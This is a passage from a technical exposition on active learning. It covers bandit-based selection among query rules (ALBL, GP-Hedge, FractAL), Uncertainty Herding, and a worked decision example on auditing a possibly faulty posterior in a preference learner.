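$$w_k \leftarrow w_k \exp\left(\frac{p_{\min}}{2}\left[\hat r_k + \frac{1}{p_k}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{KT}}\right]\right).$$

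Here $\hat r_k$ is the reward divided by $p_k$ for the rule that the system used, and zero for the others. The division compensates for how seldom the system tries some rules. The second term is an optimistic bonus for rules that it rarely picks, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. (When several rules suggest the same question, ALBL credits all of them.)

Hsu and Lin estimate accuracy from the answers already collected, using weights that correct for selection much as LURE's do. They adapted this approach from Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), *Importance Weighted Active Learning*. They also include a rule that picks at random from the whole pool, so every question has some chance of being chosen. The estimate is unbiased for a fixed model, but ALBL applies it to a model trained on the same answers, so it can overstate the model's accuracy.

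On six small classification data sets with four rules, ALBL nearly always did about as well as whichever rule was best at that point. In 42 comparisons with the best rule, it won 3, tied 37 and lost 2. Against the worst rule, it won 25 and tied 17. Each experiment had only ten runs, so real differences may have gone undetected in many of the ties.

#### The price of finding the best rule

With rewards between 0 and 1, Exp4.P's total reward is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most roughly

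$$6\sqrt{KT\ln(K/\delta)}$$

below that of the best single rule. For four rules and 95 per cent confidence, this is about $25\sqrt T$. Until about round 630 it exceeds the largest possible total reward, so the guarantee says nothing. Bringing the average shortfall down to 0.1 per round takes about 63,000 rounds. Real problems are usually kinder than the worst case, but a preference study with 40 questions per person is far outside the range of the theory.

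Noise is the main difficulty, because one more answer typically changes a model's accuracy very little. The system also gets a result only for the rule it used. The best rule can change as answers accumulate, since one that works well with 20 answers may work badly with 200. *CAAL* (2026), which gives the bandit information about the current state of learning, likewise describes the reward as generally non-stationary.

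In *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning*, Gupta and Lopez (2026) tested five existing methods for choosing among rules, including ALBL, on seven tasks. Each method did worse than random selection on at least one task. On an image task with three rules, ALBL reached 67.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.4 for random selection and 71.2 for the best rule in hindsight. ALBL had only about ten rounds to learn, and it kept switching between rules. But fixing one rule in advance was also risky, because the worst rule on the image task was among the best on all three ordinary regression tasks.

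Their own method, FractAL, splits every batch among the rules, so it gets feedback on each rule in every round. It estimates how much the error on a validation set would fall if the answers from one rule counted slightly more, and shifts the next batch towards the rules that helped. FractAL matched or beat random selection and the other methods on all seven tasks, with 70.2 per cent on the image task. It needs a separate audit set, which on the image task took 1,024 validation labels on top of about 5,000 for training. On two genetic tasks, 40 validation labels and batches of 35 were enough.

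#### GP-Hedge

One can avoid most of the noise by estimating a reward for every rule, including those the system did not use. In GP-Hedge, by Brochu, Hoffman and de Freitas (2010), in *Portfolio Allocation for Bayesian Optimization*, the learner is searching for the highest point of an unknown function. Each rule nominates a point, and the learner follows rule $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\eta g_i}$, where $\eta$ sets how fast it commits. After updating its Gaussian-process posterior, it adds the posterior mean at each rule's nominee to that rule's total:

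$$g_i \leftarrow g_i + \mu_t(x_t^i).$$

With four rules and rewards between 0 and 1, the standard guarantee for this kind of update limits the shortfall to about $0.83\sqrt T$, or roughly 5 out of a possible 40 after 40 rounds. This limit is thirty times tighter than the one for Exp4.P.

However, the shortfall is relative to the rewards that the posterior assigns. If a preference learner scored rules by its own estimates of information gain, errors in the posterior would also make the scores wrong. In the two-weight example, the clearance question has a higher estimated information gain than the speed question under the faulty posterior, so any rule that selected the speed question would lose weight, and the learner would settle on plain selection.

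GP-Hedge beat the best individual rule in almost all of its tests on three standard functions, and adding six poor rules to the original three improved it further. But Brochu and colleagues had fitted the Gaussian process's settings beforehand on a large sample of points, so these tests give little evidence of how well GP-Hedge works when the posterior is wrong.

Both kinds of guarantee are also limited, as Brochu and colleagues stress, because they are based on what each rule suggested along the path the learner actually took. A learner that had used the best rule from the start would have collected different data and could have done much better.

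### Shifting from coverage to uncertainty

A rule can also be designed to change as answers accumulate, without being compared with other rules. In *Uncertainty Herding*, Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024) observe that choosing uncertain items can do worse than random selection when labels are few, presumably because the model's uncertainty is still unreliable. Choosing representative items works well at that stage but falls behind later.

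Their method adds items one at a time to the labelled set $S$, each time picking the one that most increases

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} U(x_n)\,\max_{x' \in S} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert g(x_n) - g(x')\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

$U$ is the model's uncertainty about an item, and $g$ is the item's position in a fixed feature space. An item is covered if something in $S$ is close to it, and covering a more uncertain item counts for more. If $U$ is the same everywhere, the rule doesn't depend on the model and spreads the selected items over the pool. If $\sigma$ is tiny, each item covers only itself, and the rule selects the most uncertain items.

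The method sets both dials from the data:

- It trains on part of the labelled set and checks calibration on the rest. It then divides the model's raw scores by whichever temperature gives the lowest calibration error. A poor early model usually needs a high temperature, which pushes all its predictions towards even odds and makes $U$ nearly constant.
- It sets $\sigma$ to the smallest distance between two labelled items, which shrinks as labels accumulate.

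The table shows the average gain in accuracy over random selection, in percentage points, on two image data sets. Margin uses uncertainty alone, and MaxHerding uses coverage alone.

| Rule | CIFAR-100, few labels | CIFAR-100, medium | CIFAR-100, many | ImageNet, few | ImageNet, many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −0.3 | −0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| MaxHerding | 4.1 | 2.8 | −2.2 | 10.6 | −1.2 |
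| Uncertainty Herding | 5.5 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 11.2 | 2.0 |

Uncertainty Herding had the largest gain in every column, and the same was true on the three other data sets. Bae and colleagues chose the boundaries between few, medium and many labels by hand, so the exact averages depend on those choices. When its settings were fixed instead of adjusted automatically, the method did slightly worse than MaxHerding with few or medium numbers of labels and worse than Margin with many.

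These were image classifiers, and Oh and colleagues say they did not test the method for preferences. With preferences, the calibration check could miss the robot's confusion of slowness with clearance, because it uses answers to chosen questions. Answers to random audit questions would be a better basis for setting the temperature, if the pool contains enough questions that separate slowness from clearance.

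The temperature would also work differently if $U$ were information gain. Dividing every sampled reward gap by a large temperature shrinks all the gains by about the same factor, so their ratios stay nearly unchanged. With the faulty posterior in the two-weight example, the clearance question would keep about twice the weight of the speed question at any high temperature, and the rule would never reach the pure coverage that protects it from a bad model.

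### From an estimated chance to a choice

Suppose a designer has checked 20 earlier posteriors from similar projects and found that 6 had the same fault as in the two-weight example. The estimated chance of a wrong posterior is then 30 per cent. Before choosing a hedge, the designer can audit the current posterior by asking each of 100 people the speed question twice.

Suppose a posterior fails the audit if the observed agreement is at least 1.7 standard errors above its prediction. The faulty posterior predicts 55 per cent agreement, so it fails if 64 or more pairs agree. A sound posterior fails by chance about 5 per cent of the time, and the faulty one fails about 91 per cent. By Bayes' rule, a failed audit raises the probability that the posterior is faulty from 30 per cent to about 90 per cent, and a passed audit lowers it to about 4 per cent.

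The table combines these chances with the losses and gains worked out earlier. The last three columns give the expected change in bits relative to plain selection. The rows for 20 questions assume that a wrong posterior stays wrong.

| Hedge | Break-even | Audit passed (4%) | No audit (30%) | Audit failed (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of two, questions must differ | 26% | −0.11 | +0.02 | +0.32 |
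| Batch of two, both random | 38% | −0.17 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| 20 questions, split evenly | under 1% | +0.04 | +0.40 | +1.21 |
| 20 different questions, 98 of 100 useless | never | −2.46 | −2.11 | −1.30 |

For a single batch of two, the designer should require the questions to differ if there was no audit or the posterior failed it, and use plain selection if the posterior passed. Without the audit, the choice is close, because an estimate of 30 per cent from 20 cases has a standard error of 10 points, and the true chance could easily be below the break-even of 26 per cent. For 20 questions from a useful pool, an even split is better in all three columns, so the designer doesn't need the audit.

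The audit raises the expected gain of each later batch by about 0.08 bits. The 200 audit answers could provide up to 79 bits, so if the designer discarded them, the system would need about a thousand later batches to make up for that loss. Learning from the answers after checking them avoids most of it.

After a failed audit, it may be better to correct the posterior than to hedge. An agreement rate of 70 per cent, give or take one standard error, corresponds to a speed variance between about 2.4 and 7. Any value in that range is above the clearance variance of 1, so plain selection would choose questions about speed again. This correction is practical with two weights, but with 15 features, checking each one would take 1,500 pairs and still leave combinations of features unchecked.

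The break-even figures depend heavily on the example. If the faulty speed variance were 0.9 instead of 0.5, plain selection would already choose one question of each kind for a batch of two, so requiring them to differ would never bring a gain. If the exact speed variance were 1.2 instead of 4, the requirement would cause no loss. The quality of the pool matters even more. Adding 98 useless questions turns the safest hedge in the table into the worst, whatever the chance of a wrong posterior, so a designer should look at the pool before estimating that chance.
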